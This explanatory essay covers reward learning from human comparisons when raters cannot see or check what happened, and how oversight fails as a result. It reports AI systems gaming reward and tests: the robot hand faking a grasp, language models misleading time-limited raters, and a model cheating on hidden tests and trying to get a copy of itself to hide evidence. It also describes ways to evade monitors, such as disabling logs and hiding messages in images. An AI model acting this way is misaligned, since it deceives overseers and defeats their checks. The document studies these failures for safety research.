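# Learning human values from comparisons of trajectories when raters cannot see what happened

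## How comparisons of trajectories teach an AI what people want

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its behaviour. A person looks at two records of what the system did and picks the better one. Engineers collect many such picks, fit a second model to predict them, and then train the system to behave in ways that the second model scores highly. This is useful because most goals are hard to write down. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that cleans a table. It is unclear how to define "clean" in terms of the robot's sensor readings, and a robot trained on a rough formula often satisfies the formula without doing what people wanted. Most people can still compare two attempts at cleaning the table and pick the better one.

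However, a pick reflects what the person believes happened. If she has missed something, her pick rewards the attempt that looked better, and the system learns to make its attempts look good. Researchers have studied this problem in simulated robots, in language models and in theory, and have proposed several ways to address it.

### The vocabulary, on one dinner table

For a household robot that clears the table after dinner, the *state* is the whole situation at one moment, including where each plate is, which dishes are chipped, and where the robot's arm is. An *action* is what the robot does next, such as closing its gripper. A *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions in one complete run, from the first plate to the last, and a *segment* is a few seconds of that trajectory. The robot's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

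The *rater* is the person, or the AI standing in for one, who says which of two trajectories is better. The *return* of a trajectory, written G, is the total value the rater would give it if they knew everything that happened. A chipped dish therefore lowers the return even if nobody has noticed the chip. In most of the mathematics, G is a sum of rewards, one per step. The *observation* is what the rater actually sees, such as a video of the table. The *reward model* is the model that engineers fit to raters' choices and then use to score new behaviour during training.

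### From choices to scores

To learn returns from choices, engineers need an assumption about how the two relate. The usual one is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β(G(A) − G(B))), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The positive number β measures the rater's consistency. When β is near zero, she picks almost at random, and when it is large, she nearly always picks the trajectory with the higher return. She is most likely to make a mistake when the two returns are close. Statisticians call this formula the Bradley–Terry model and have used it since 1952. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' points gives the chance that one beats the other.

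Suppose that in trajectory A the robot clears everything except one glass, for a return of 3. In trajectory B it clears everything but chips a serving dish and puts it back in the cupboard, for a return of 1. With β = 1, a rater who knows all this prefers A with probability σ(3 − 1) = 0.88.

If she instead has only a video of the table, she sees a spotless table at the end of B, knows nothing about the dish, and takes B to be worth 4. The probability that she prefers A falls to σ(3 − 4) = 0.27. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) models such a rater's choices this way, replacing the true return with the return she expects given what she saw.

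We fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until the formula, with scores in place of returns, gives high probability to the choices raters made. The standard loss is the negative logarithm of each choice's probability, summed over all comparisons. If our rater picks B in 73 comparisons out of 100, the best fit puts B's score above A's by log(73/27), or about 1. A's true return is 2 higher than B's, so training on these scores pushes the robot towards chipping dishes and hiding them.

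More comparisons from the same rater would only tighten the estimate around the wrong number. No one could detect the error from the data, because a fully informed rater who did not mind chipped dishes and really valued B at 4 would make the same choices at the same rates.

### What unlimited comparisons reveal when the rater sees everything

In theory, returns are much easier to infer from comparisons when raters observe everything. Because σ is invertible, each choice probability determines the difference between two returns. If β is 1 and raters prefer A to B 88% of the time, then G(A) − G(B) = 2. If they prefer B to a third trajectory C 73% of the time, then G(B) − G(C) = 1, so G(A) − G(C) = 3. More comparisons of this kind determine every return once one of them is fixed. Comparisons can't show whether the three returns are 3, 1 and 0 or 103, 101 and 100, because the differences are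 the same.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) proved the underlying theorem in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. Lang and colleagues' version, stated in terms of returns, is that the full set of choice probabilities determines the return function up to an additive constant.

The leftover constant is harmless. A policy's value is its expected return, meaning the return of each trajectory times the probability that the policy produces it, summed over all trajectories. Those probabilities add up to one, so adding 100 to every return adds exactly 100 to the value of every policy, and the best policy stays the best. (If engineers do not know β, they learn the returns only up to a positive scale factor as well, and that leaves the best policy alone too.)

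The result depends on the rater making mistakes because, as Skalse and colleagues point out, her error rate shows how far apart two returns are. A rater who never errs reveals only an ordering, which may not be enough when actions have uncertain results. Suppose she ranks A above B above C. Returns of 10, 9 and 0 would fit that ranking, and so would returns of 10, 1 and 0. In both cases, a policy that produces A or C on a coin flip has an expected return of 5. A policy that always produces B is better than that if B's return is 9 and worse if it is 1, so the ranking alone can't show which policy is better.

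The theorem also needs infinite data and errors of exactly the assumed form, and Skalse and colleagues concede that real people rarely behave that way. Comparisons of whole trajectories also don't fully determine the reward for each step. Reward can shift between steps, provided that the shifts change all returns by the same amount, and the reward for unreachable events can take any value. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a robot that moves to a house where those events can happen.

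Still, these limits apply to an idealised method in which the rater ranks trajectories by what actually occurred. The dinner-table rater fails to do this, regardless of sample size.

### The 2017 algorithm

The experiments that made RLHF practical for deep neural networks are now history. Christiano and colleagues ran three processes side by side:

- The policy acts in its environment, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts it to raise the total reward that the reward model (their "reward predictor") assigns.
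- The software picks pairs of segments from those runs and sends them to a person as video clips, one to two seconds long. The person marks one as better, calls them equal, or declares them incomparable, in which case the pair drops out of the data.
- The reward predictor trains on all the answers so far, using the loss described above.

The researchers trained several predictors and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the predictors disagreed most. They called this shortcut crude, and it made results worse on some tasks. They also assumed a 10% chance that any given answer was random, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

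On eight simulated robotics tasks, agents trained with 700 comparisons nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons each. The agents learned a lot on most games and beat the conventional method on some, but with human feedback the agent never got past the first level of Qbert. The researchers suspected that short clips of that game are confusing to judge. In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat after 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time. Nobody had a reward function for this behavior. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agents did.

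The timing of the comparisons also mattered. When the researchers collected them all at the start of training, the predictor captured only part of the goal. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless identical volleys.

According to the appendix, the original robotics tasks penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. A person watching a video cannot see torques, so the researchers removed the penalty. This is sensible for a benchmark, but it means the robotics results provide little evidence about what happens when a task keeps a penalty that raters cannot see.

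### Clips or whole trajectories

Five years earlier, in *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) asked an expert to judge entire trajectories. Their agent demonstrates a trajectory, the expert says whether it is better than the best one so far, and the agent uses the answer to choose what to try next.

One test simulated a cancer patient over twelve months of treatment. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but raises toxicity, and the tumour and the toxicity each make the other grow. A formula stood in for the expert and ranked a run higher if it ended with a smaller sum of tumour size and toxicity. After about 15 rankings, the method performed as well as a rival method that had started from an expert's demonstration.

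A rater who saw only one month of a year-long cancer treatment could hardly judge whether it helped. In a month of heavy dosing, the tumour shrinks and toxicity climbs, but whether the patient ends up better off depends on the other eleven months. A whole trajectory includes the delayed effects, so the rater can judge them too.

Full runs take raters longer to compare than short clips. Christiano and colleagues estimated that they collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as this earlier line of work with less than ten times the human effort, so comparing clips would take less than a tenth of the effort of comparing full runs. The figure is rough because a formula did the ranking in the 2012 tests. In their own data, the model learned more per clip from longer clips, but less per frame.

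It is also hard to tell which parts of a long trajectory led to a rater's judgment. Akrour and colleagues remarked that an expert may dislike a trajectory because of a few fragments. In *PAWS*, Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026) show that the problem remains within segments, because many different step-by-step scores add up to the same total and so fit the same label equally well. They still use segments because, they argue, people's preferences over long trajectories are hard to collect reliably.

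Raters who compare short clips still have to guess what will happen after each clip ends. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, give the example of someone who compares clips of chess games and cares only about winning. He will often prefer the clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because he expects a win to follow. A reward model that adds up only the rewards inside the clip, as the 2017 model does, will treat capturing queens as a goal in itself.

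Their remedy is to fit two functions at once, one for the rewards inside the clip and one for the value that the rater expects from the position where the clip stops. Under their assumptions, the first function is correct even if the rater's expectations are wrong, and simulations support this. This helps, but the method separates out only the rater's beliefs about what comes after the clip. It still assumes that the rater knows what happened during the clip.

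### Three gaps between the rater and the return

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) distinguishes three reasons why a person may be unable to report the return of a trajectory.

A rater may not be able to see what happened in a trajectory. For example, a dish may be in the cupboard while the camera points at the table. An early and much-cited case is a simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball.

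A rater may have the complete record and still be unable to judge it. For example, she may see every line of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture and be unable to tell whether the proof is correct.

Or she may see and understand everything but not know her own values well enough to score the result, because she can't say how many forgotten glasses are as bad as one chipped dish.

Comparisons help most with the third gap, since choosing between two runs is easier than scoring either of them. They don't help with the first, because a rater who has not seen the chip can't take it into account whether she is choosing or scoring. The second gap distorts the data in the same way as the first, because in both cases she rewards the features she believes the trajectory has. The 0.27 in the worked example is the same whether she missed the chip or saw it and took it for part of the pattern.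 But the two gaps need different repairs, since a second camera inside the cupboard closes the first gap but doesn't help with the proof.

### Ambitious value learning

The largest hope for data like this is ambitious value learning, which the AI researcher Rohin Shah described in a 2018 essay, *What is ambitious value learning?* The aim is to use human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function that captures what people care about well enough that an AI maximising it could do better for people than they could do for themselves. Imitation can't achieve this, because even a perfect imitator only matches the person it copies.

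Shah presents the idea as a way to *define* the right behaviour. He assumes unlimited computing power and unlimited data, including data from experiments that place a person in any simulated world with false memories of how she got there. He expects the project to be difficult and probably the wrong thing to aim for.

One reason is that people make mistakes. To do better than they do, a system needs a model of which of their choices are errors, which someone has to supply. A commenter on the essay worried that a person with other life experiences would have other values, so it is unclear whose utility function the simulated worlds would reveal. Shah replied that anyone who takes this worry seriously has reason to doubt every scheme in which an AI maximises a person's "true" utility function.

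The theorem about unlimited comparisons is a small, exact version of the same hope, and it shows where the first objection applies. The function σ models mistakes as random slips between options that the rater understands correctly. Our rater's preference for the chipped dish is instead a consistent error in one direction, and the standard fit counts it as part of what the rater values.

### Comparisons in 2026

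Developers now use human comparisons alongside other sources of reward. When a program can check an answer, they use the result as the reward, and *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) lists mathematical correctness and code execution among the usual signals. AI raters can also do the comparing, at much lower cost than people. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, represents this by replacing the human's choice probability with the AI's, which leaves open how well the AI's choices match human judgment and how its bias affects what the system learns. For open-ended work, several groups have an AI grade answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria, and often use human comparisons to train the models that write or apply it. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026)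 rewards a rubric writer when its rubric ranks two research reports the way human annotators did, and *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026) uses pairwise preferences to train both the rubric writer and the AI judge that applies the rubric. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 still lists preference data used during reinforcement learning among the model's training text.

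## The simulated robot hand that only seemed to grasp a ball

The best-known policy that learned to look good to its raters came from the same project as the backflip. OpenAI's 2017 blog post about the algorithm, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects (a ball, in most retellings). The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it, and the raters rewarded it even though it wasn't holding the object.

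The researchers then added thick white lines to the scene to help raters judge depth. OpenAI reports that this dealt with the problem, but gives no figures for how often the hand really grasped the object before or after the change.

### How training found the trick

A camera flattens depth. In a simple pinhole camera, a point x to the side of the lens and z in front of it appears at a distance from the centre of the image proportional to x/z. An object 10 cm to the side and 100 cm away has x/z = 0.1, and so does a hand 8 cm to the side and 80 cm away. The two overlap on the screen even though the hand is 20 cm closer to the camera. The main clue is that the hand looks 25% larger than it would at the object's distance, and a rater who doesn't know how large it should look will probably miss that.

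At the start of training, the policy moves more or less at random. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 of the first 1,000 runs end with the hand hovering in front of the object, and one ends in a real grasp. The raters can't tell those 21 runs apart, and they prefer all of them to the other 979. The reward model therefore gives hovering and grasping about the same score. This would happen even if the model's input included the exact position of every finger, because the raters' choices don't depend on whether the fingers touch anything.

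Hovering then gets as much reward as grasping and happens 20 times as often, so it is reinforced roughly 20 times as much. It is also much easier, because the hand can hover at many points along the line from the camera to the object, while grasping requires the fingers to close around the object in the right place and with enough force. Once nearly every run ends in a convincing hover, learning to grasp would not increase the policy's reward.

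None of these steps requires the policy to aim to deceive or to have any representation of the rater or the camera. OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators", which fairly describes the effect, but the raters' choices and the training algorithm together produced it.

The endless volleys in Pong had a different cause. DeepMind's companion post, *Learning through human feedback*, explains that the agent kept exploring after the feedback stopped, and the reward predictor sometimes overestimated the reward in situations that nobody had rated. Further feedback can correct this, since anyone watching can see that the volleys lead nowhere, but it would not have corrected the robot hand's behavior as long as every new comparison used the same view.

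The robot hand is a single anecdote, so we can't infer from it how often this kind of failure happens. But it shows that the failure can happen without a sophisticated AI or careless raters.

### Informed oversight

Paul Christiano, the 2017 paper's first author, had described the general problem in 2016 and named it *informed oversight*. An overseer, who gives the reward, can reliably reward good actions only if she knows what the agent knows about them.

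His main example was plagiarism, which William Saunders spells out in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. An agent has to write an original critical analysis, using a library for research. The library is so large that the overseer can look at only a small fraction of the books while scoring the essay. If the agent copies from an obscure book, the essay may look excellent. The overseer may be a better critic and writer than the agent, but only the agent knows which book to check.

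A formal version comes from jessicat (2016), in *Informed oversight*, an entry on a site that explains ideas in AI alignment. Call the agent A and the overseer B. A produces an action y, such as an essay, whose true value by B's own values is U(y). B gives it the reward B(y). The reward creates the right incentive if B(y) is an *efficient* estimate of U(y) relative to A, which roughly means that A can't predict whether the estimate is too high or too low:

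E_A[U(y) − B(y)] = 0 for every action y that A might choose.

Here E_A is the average according to A's beliefs. If the condition holds, the reward A expects from each action equals the value A expects it to have, so the same action maximises both.

Suppose a copied essay looks like an 8 out of 10 to B but is worth 0 to her, while the best honest essay A can write looks like a 6 and is worth 6. The average difference between an essay's worth and how it looks to B is 0 for the honest essay and −8 for the copied one. A knows this, so A earns more by copying.

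B can meet the condition even if she overrates some essays and underrates others, provided that A can't tell which. This is a weaker requirement than knowing everything, and it makes the problem look easier to solve.

However, the robot hand example suggests that the condition, read literally, is too weak. When training began, the hand's policy contained almost no information about the mistakes its raters would make. Training still found a mistake through trial and error and reinforced the behavior that exploited it. For a system trained this way, B's reward must also be free of errors that training can find by chance, whether or not the agent could have predicted them.

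### Why a smarter overseer can still miss the fact

In jessicat's setup, B is smarter than A, but the examples show why this isn't enough. One uses SHA-256, a function that turns any input into a string of 256 bits. It is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to reverse it. Suppose that B values strings produced from an input that begins with 111. A can choose such an input, compute the string and give it to B. B sees only the string and can't tell whether the input began with 111. B's greater intelligence doesn't help, because B would have to work backwards from the string to the input A chose.

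In this case A can reveal the input, and B can check it immediately. A comment under Arbital's *Informed oversight* points out that this works only when a short proof can show that an action is good. When actions are good because they lack a hidden flaw, a short proof can only show that an action is bad.

The entry's example is a cat picture with no secret message encoded in its pixels. A could prove that a picture contains a message by decoding it, but no short proof shows that a picture contains none. B therefore has to give both kinds of picture the same score. If the score is low, A has no incentive to produce pictures without messages, and if it is high, B also rewards pictures with them.

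Failure is also easier to prove than success when checking an essay for plagiarism or judging a robot that clears the dinner table. One book can prove that the essay was copied, and a shard in the bin can prove that the robot broke a dish, but nothing so simple can prove that the essay is original or that the robot broke nothing. An agent pursuing reward will readily supply evidence that it did well, but in these cases the overseer needs evidence that it did badly.

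### More sensors and better views

The obvious response to the robot hand is to give raters a better view, such as from a second camera at the side. From one camera, the hand appears to be at the object if it lies anywhere on the line from the camera through the object. A second camera adds a second line, and the two lines cross only at the object, so a hand that appears to be at the object in both views must be there.

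The hand might still not be holding anything, since open fingers resting against an object can look like a grip. Engineers could add force sensors to the fingertips, or raters could insist on seeing the robot lift the object. The best argument for adding sensors is that they only need to make faking harder than doing the task, not rule out every fake. A hand that has to touch the object and lift it in full view of two cameras has few ways left to fake a grasp. For a robot with limited abilities and a task with a visible result, a few well-placed sensors may be all raters need.

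But somebody has to find out what really happened to learn that the raters need another view and which sensor is missing. This is easy in a simulator, because the software stores the positions of the hand and the object, and a suspicious researcher can look them up. The researchers added the white lines after they noticed the trick.

The system must also be unable to tamper with the sensors. For example, a program that guards a computer network might earn reward whenever its owner sees no sign of an attack. It can earn the reward by stopping attacks or by disabling the logs that would have recorded them. Extra logs make the second option harder, but a capable enough program could disable those too. The SmartVault, a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond, is an extreme case of this problem.

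More sensors also don't help an overseer like B, who has every pixel of the cat picture but still can't judge it, just as the rater can't judge the unreadable proof.

### Random checks and large penalties

For the plagiarism case, Saunders proposes that an overseer who can't inspect everything closely should inspect a small random sample. When a check exposes a forbidden action, the agent receives a penalty inversely proportional to the chance of catching that action. He credits the principle to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe when it is less certain.

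Suppose the library has 10,000 books and the overseer reads 10 random ones for each essay. If the agent copied from one book, she has a 0.1% chance of finding that book. With a penalty of 8,000, a copied essay that would have earned 8 has an expected reward of 0.999 × 8 − 0.001 × 8,000, or just below zero, while the honest essay still earns 6.

The scheme needs a check with some chance of exposing the flaw, because no penalty is large enough if that chance is zero. Studying the robot hand's original video more closely may offer almost no chance. Checking 5% of the runs from a second angle would offer a better one, and it would take much less work than showing raters two videos every time.

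Saunders acknowledges that the scheme also needs an agent that understands the penalty. A policy that learns only by trial and error might copy hundreds of essays before receiving its first penalty. False alarms are another danger. If the overseer wrongly accuses one honest essay in a thousand, the expected reward of an honest essay falls from 6 to about −2, and the agent would do better to write nothing.

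An agent that isn't sure what is forbidden would also become cautious in unhelpful ways. Saunders imagines one choosing between analysing Shakespeare and analysing an obscure blog post. The agent might accidentally repeat one of the many books on Shakespeare, so it picks the blog post even if the overseer would get more from an essay on Shakespeare. It would also prefer actions whose flaws, if any, are hard to detect.

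### Access to the agent's reasoning

If A knows something B doesn't, B could look at A's thinking as well as its action. jessicat observes that B could then use all of A's information, provided B understands how A's mind works. To detect plagiarism, B might only need to read a log of the books A opened. But if A absorbed a book during training, the text may be spread across millions of numerical weights and won't appear in any log.

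The robot hand is a harder case for this remedy than it first appears. Its policy turned information about the scene into movements, and even a perfect reading of that computation might reveal no intent to deceive anyone. The overseer would need to find out whether the fingers were touching the ball, which would be simpler to check in the simulator.

Christiano raised the possibility of instead adding a bonus to the agent's ordinary reward when it gives an informative explanation of its actions. But an honest explanation of a bad action lowers the overseer's opinion of that action, so the agent may do better by not explaining it.

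Saunders suggests a way around this in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*. The overseer scores each action before reading its explanation, but she remembers all the earlier explanations and rewards only information that is new to her. An agent that has found a way to cheat does best to use it once and explain it, because it is rewarded for both the action and the explanation. The next time, she recognises the cheat and rewards neither.

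This would work well if each explanation taught the overseer to recognise a whole class of cheats. Saunders concedes that it fails for cheats that nobody can explain in a general way. He also expects that an agent may be able to use a cheat for some time before it can explain it, and during that time the overseer cannot detect the problem.

### Spreading the choice

*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* proposes another approach, which tries to work without the missing knowledge. The agent gets a bonus for being unpredictable, so it spreads its choices over many actions that look good instead of settling on one that may be secretly bad. This helps if most actions that look good are good.

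According to a reply to the proposal, flawed plans may far outnumber good ones, because a good plan has to get every step right, whereas a plan with a subtle bug in one step can often vary freely in the others. In the robot hand example, with 20 hovers for every real grasp, an agent that chose evenly among the runs that looked good would grasp the object about once in 21 attempts.

### Christiano's later view

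By February 2017, Christiano thought that approaches to oversight and reward learning were much closer to working than approaches to reliability, which is the problem of getting a model to behave acceptably on inputs unlike those it trained on. In later discussions he still called informed oversight a prerequisite for rewarding the right behaviour and for adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and then train it not to. Developers who find such an input still have to recognise the misbehaviour.

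## Human raters short of time, and AI critics that help them

The raters who watched the robot hand could not see whether its fingers touched the ball. Raters can make the same kind of mistake even when they can see all the evidence, if they lack the time or skill to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with 45 paid raters. The raters approved more of the language models' work after the models were trained with RLHF, but hardly any more of it was correct.

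### Two tasks with known answers

One task was reading comprehension. Each question came with a passage of about 5,000 tokens (perhaps 3,700 words) and two possible answers. The model picked an answer and argued for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had already settled which answer was right. The raters saw the question, the argument and the whole passage, and had three minutes to decide. At 250 words a minute, they could read about a fifth of the passage.

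The other task was programming. A program counted as correct if it passed every unit test for its problem. Each unit test checks that a given input produces the right output, and problems had 34 tests on average. Raters had ten minutes and didn't see these tests, but they could write and run their own.

The researchers dropped careless applicants in a trial round, then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. They paid more for correct judgments and did not tell raters whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF. The models were Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder, each with about 7 billion parameters, which makes them far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

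The time-limited raters judged the results of training but did not supply the reward. For reading, the researchers tried one reward model trained on people's earlier judgments of arguments about such passages and another trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two chatbots' answers. For programming, they had too few human judgments to fit a reward model. Raters in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest official tests. This reward correlated with raters' judgments at 0.59, almost as well as raters correlated with each other (0.63) and better than true correctness did (0.49).

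### More approval for wrong answers

Each rater error rate below is the share of all judgments that were wrong. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that raters approved, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Rater error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
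|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, earlier judgments of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first row, raters ended up wrong more often than if they had flipped a coin.

For the Chatbot Arena reward, Wen and colleagues also report that correctness fell by 1.8 points, which is enough to work out where the extra approvals went. Let A be the share of outputs that raters approve, C the share that are correct, and W the share that are wrong but approved. Raters err by approving wrong outputs or by rejecting correct ones, so the error rate is E = W + (C − (A − W)), which gives

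W = (A + E − C) / 2.

The share of answers that raters approved rose by 9.4 points, the share they misjudged rose by 7.4, and the share that were correct fell by 1.8. These changes imply that the share of answers that were wrong but approved rose by 9.3 points, while the share that were correct and approved rose by only 0.1.

The raters put in at least as much effort with the trained model. They used their full three minutes on the reading task with both models, and they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for at least 71% of raters in every setting, so a few gullible people did not drive the result. The evidence is weakest for programming, with 10 raters and a p-value of 0.049.

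A rater's lack of time has the same effect on training as the camera angle in the robot hand example. A rater who never reaches the paragraph that refutes an argument gives the same rating as one who was never shown that paragraph. But this problem is easier to fix, because the missing fact is in the text and a rater with more time could find it.

### How the outputs changed

On one question about open-access publishing, the trained model supported its wrong answer with invented economic statistics, and a rater agreed, citing the statistics. The model had also invented evidence before RLHF, but raters often found it irrelevant or nonsensical. Its earlier arguments sometimes defended one answer at the start and the other at the end, but they became more consistent after training.

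Before RLHF, the model's incorrect programs typically failed the first test a rater tried, but afterwards some passed all three to five of the rater's tests. In one pair, the rater accepted only the later program, although it passed 26.8% of the official tests and the earlier one passed 58.3%. The later programs were also harder to read, with more tangled logic and fewer helper functions (named blocks that each do one small job), and they contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that raters looked for first. Raters who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their tests, and RLHF had rewarded the model for passing similar tests.

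As a control, the researchers trained the models on true correctness instead. Correctness rose, and the false-positive rate rose much less than it had under the imperfect rewards. The training method was the same, which suggests that the reward caused the difference.

Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the bad outputs with a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activity. Earlier researchers had used a similar probe on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, and it scored 99.3%, where guessing scores 50%. On Wen and colleagues' own models, the probe did little better than guessing. A detector that works on planted deception may therefore miss deception that training produces by accident.

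### A dispute about the training setup

Researchers often cited these results as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, checked the code and found that much of the setup differed greatly from ordinary RLHF.

During training on the reading task, the software cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens. GPT-4o rated about 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from what remained. The reward models never received the story. In reruns of the original setup, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time.

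The human raters could consult the whole story, but the reward model could not check an answer against it, and the model being trained usually couldn't find the correct answer. That left little to reward except persuasive writing. The training therefore resembles the robot hand example more closely than the paper suggests, because the reward could not depend on whether the answer was correct.

The critics reran the Chatbot Arena setting with a newer model, Llama 3.1, which reasoned step by step. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the learned reward rose with it. When they cut the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, although it no longer fell while the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains why the model learned so little, but it doesn't fully explain why accuracy fell in the original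 experiment.

The original team replied that the limits were part of the design, since real evaluators also work with limited information. This fairly describes many raters, but it is a weaker defence of the shortened stories, because developers would normally want the model itself to be able to find the right answer. The paper also mentions neither restriction.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but question how large the effect is in standard RLHF. They found that roughly a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short. Outputs were limited to 384 tokens, which may itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

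Raters did approve these wrong outputs more often, but we can't assume that the size of the increase is typical of RLHF. The programming result is more reliable than the reading result, because most of the programming problems were not cut off and the reward at least depended on what the programs did.

### Long runs by AI agents

An AI agent can act for hours before anyone looks at its work. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, a failed run averages 73 messages and 65,100 tokens, about 13 times the length of the reading passages. Annotators for another dataset, *Counsel* (2026), needed about 20 minutes per trajectory on one set of tasks and 30 on another that involved code, even though an AI judge had already flagged possible errors. Most users will spend less time than that and read only a summary.

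A test result also doesn't always show how an agent passed. In June 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, tried to estimate the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same agent software. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer, and in another it put exploits into intermediate submissions to learn about the hidden tests.

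METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

- Counting cheating runs as failures, its usual practice, gives 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.
- Discarding them gives 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, because little data remains for the longest tasks.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours.

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. The highest is at least 23 times the lowest, though they differ only in how the evaluators treated runs in which they noticed cheating. A rater who saw only the final test results would have counted all of those runs as successes, and a reward model fitted to such ratings would have favoured the cheating.

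METR had access to the model's raw reasoning, which most raters lack. OpenAI also told METR about incidents in which the model concealed misbehaviour, including attempts to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported such overt behaviour, but warned that a future model with fewer visible problems might just be better at evading detection. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, though METR states that the review did not change its conclusions.

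### How well people grade agents

Small studies suggest that people miss silent defects and don't realise it. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants worked on programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct work, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes left a defect that caused no visible failure. Participants who missed the silent defects were often highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

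A clearer display may not make raters more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) describes three user studies of an agent that operates a computer. With a standard step-by-step record, participants missed small errors that mattered. The researchers then built an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster and felt more confident, but were not meaningfully more accurate. The added confidence could make oversight worse if it leads people to check less.

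Even people who know that a run failed often disagree about why. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science looked for the step at which each failed run first went wrong. When two of them annotated the same run, they chose the same step 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. In *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three people annotated each of 110 software-engineering runs, and for 24 of the runs no two people chose the same decisive step. Locating the cause of a failure is harder than deciding whether a run succeeded, so ordinary rating is easier than these numbers suggest. But rewarding individual steps requires judgments about where a run went wrong.

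People agree more about whether an agent succeeded. For *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) asked experts to judge web agents from screenshots, actions and written reasoning. A second annotator judged a subset, and the two annotators agreed about success 89.3% of the time. These experts knew the websites and could open the test environment when the screenshots left something unclear.

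### How well AI judges grade agents

The same team compared 12 AI judges with the experts on 1,302 runs. None of the judges reached 70% precision, so more than 30% of the runs each one accepted were failures. The judges often took the agent's own account as true. In one run, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter, then wrote that it had succeeded, and the judge repeated this as fact. In another, a user asked the agent to buy a box of cereal. The agent only put it in the basket, but the judge recorded a purchase.

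Judges have improved since 2025, although the newer test is different and the scores aren't directly comparable. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) had people record themselves doing pairs of similar computer tasks, then swapped the instructions within each pair. Each recording therefore shows competent, finished work on the wrong task. In one example, the instruction is to make a logo with a triangle, but the recording shows somebody drawing a pentagon, then colouring and exporting it correctly. Half of the recordings are at least 121 steps long.

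The best judge was GPT-5.5, working as an agent that could search the record. It scored 80.9% on the hard part of the test, the average of its accuracy on good runs (71.8%) and bad runs (90.0%). Claude Opus 4.7, also working as an agent, was more lenient, with 76.7% accuracy on good runs and 75.4% on bad runs.

Search tools helped some AI judges and hurt others. GPT-5.5 scored only 68.6% when it received the whole record at once, but Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, scored higher with the whole record (77.6%) than with tools (70.4%). Like a person, an AI judge may have the complete record and still not use it well.

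Judges had the most trouble recognising unwanted side effects, where a run completes the requested work but also does something harmful. Opus 4.7 accepted a run that posted a status update to an all-staff channel that the instruction had not asked for. Checking that the requested output exists will not reveal such a mistake.

The accuracy figures may also overstate how reliable the judges would be in training. People made the recordings without trying to fool anyone, whereas a policy trained against a judge is rewarded for finding whatever the judge misses. If a judge wrongly accepts 10% of bad runs, training can make runs like those much more common, as it did with the robot's convincing hovers.

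### Critic models

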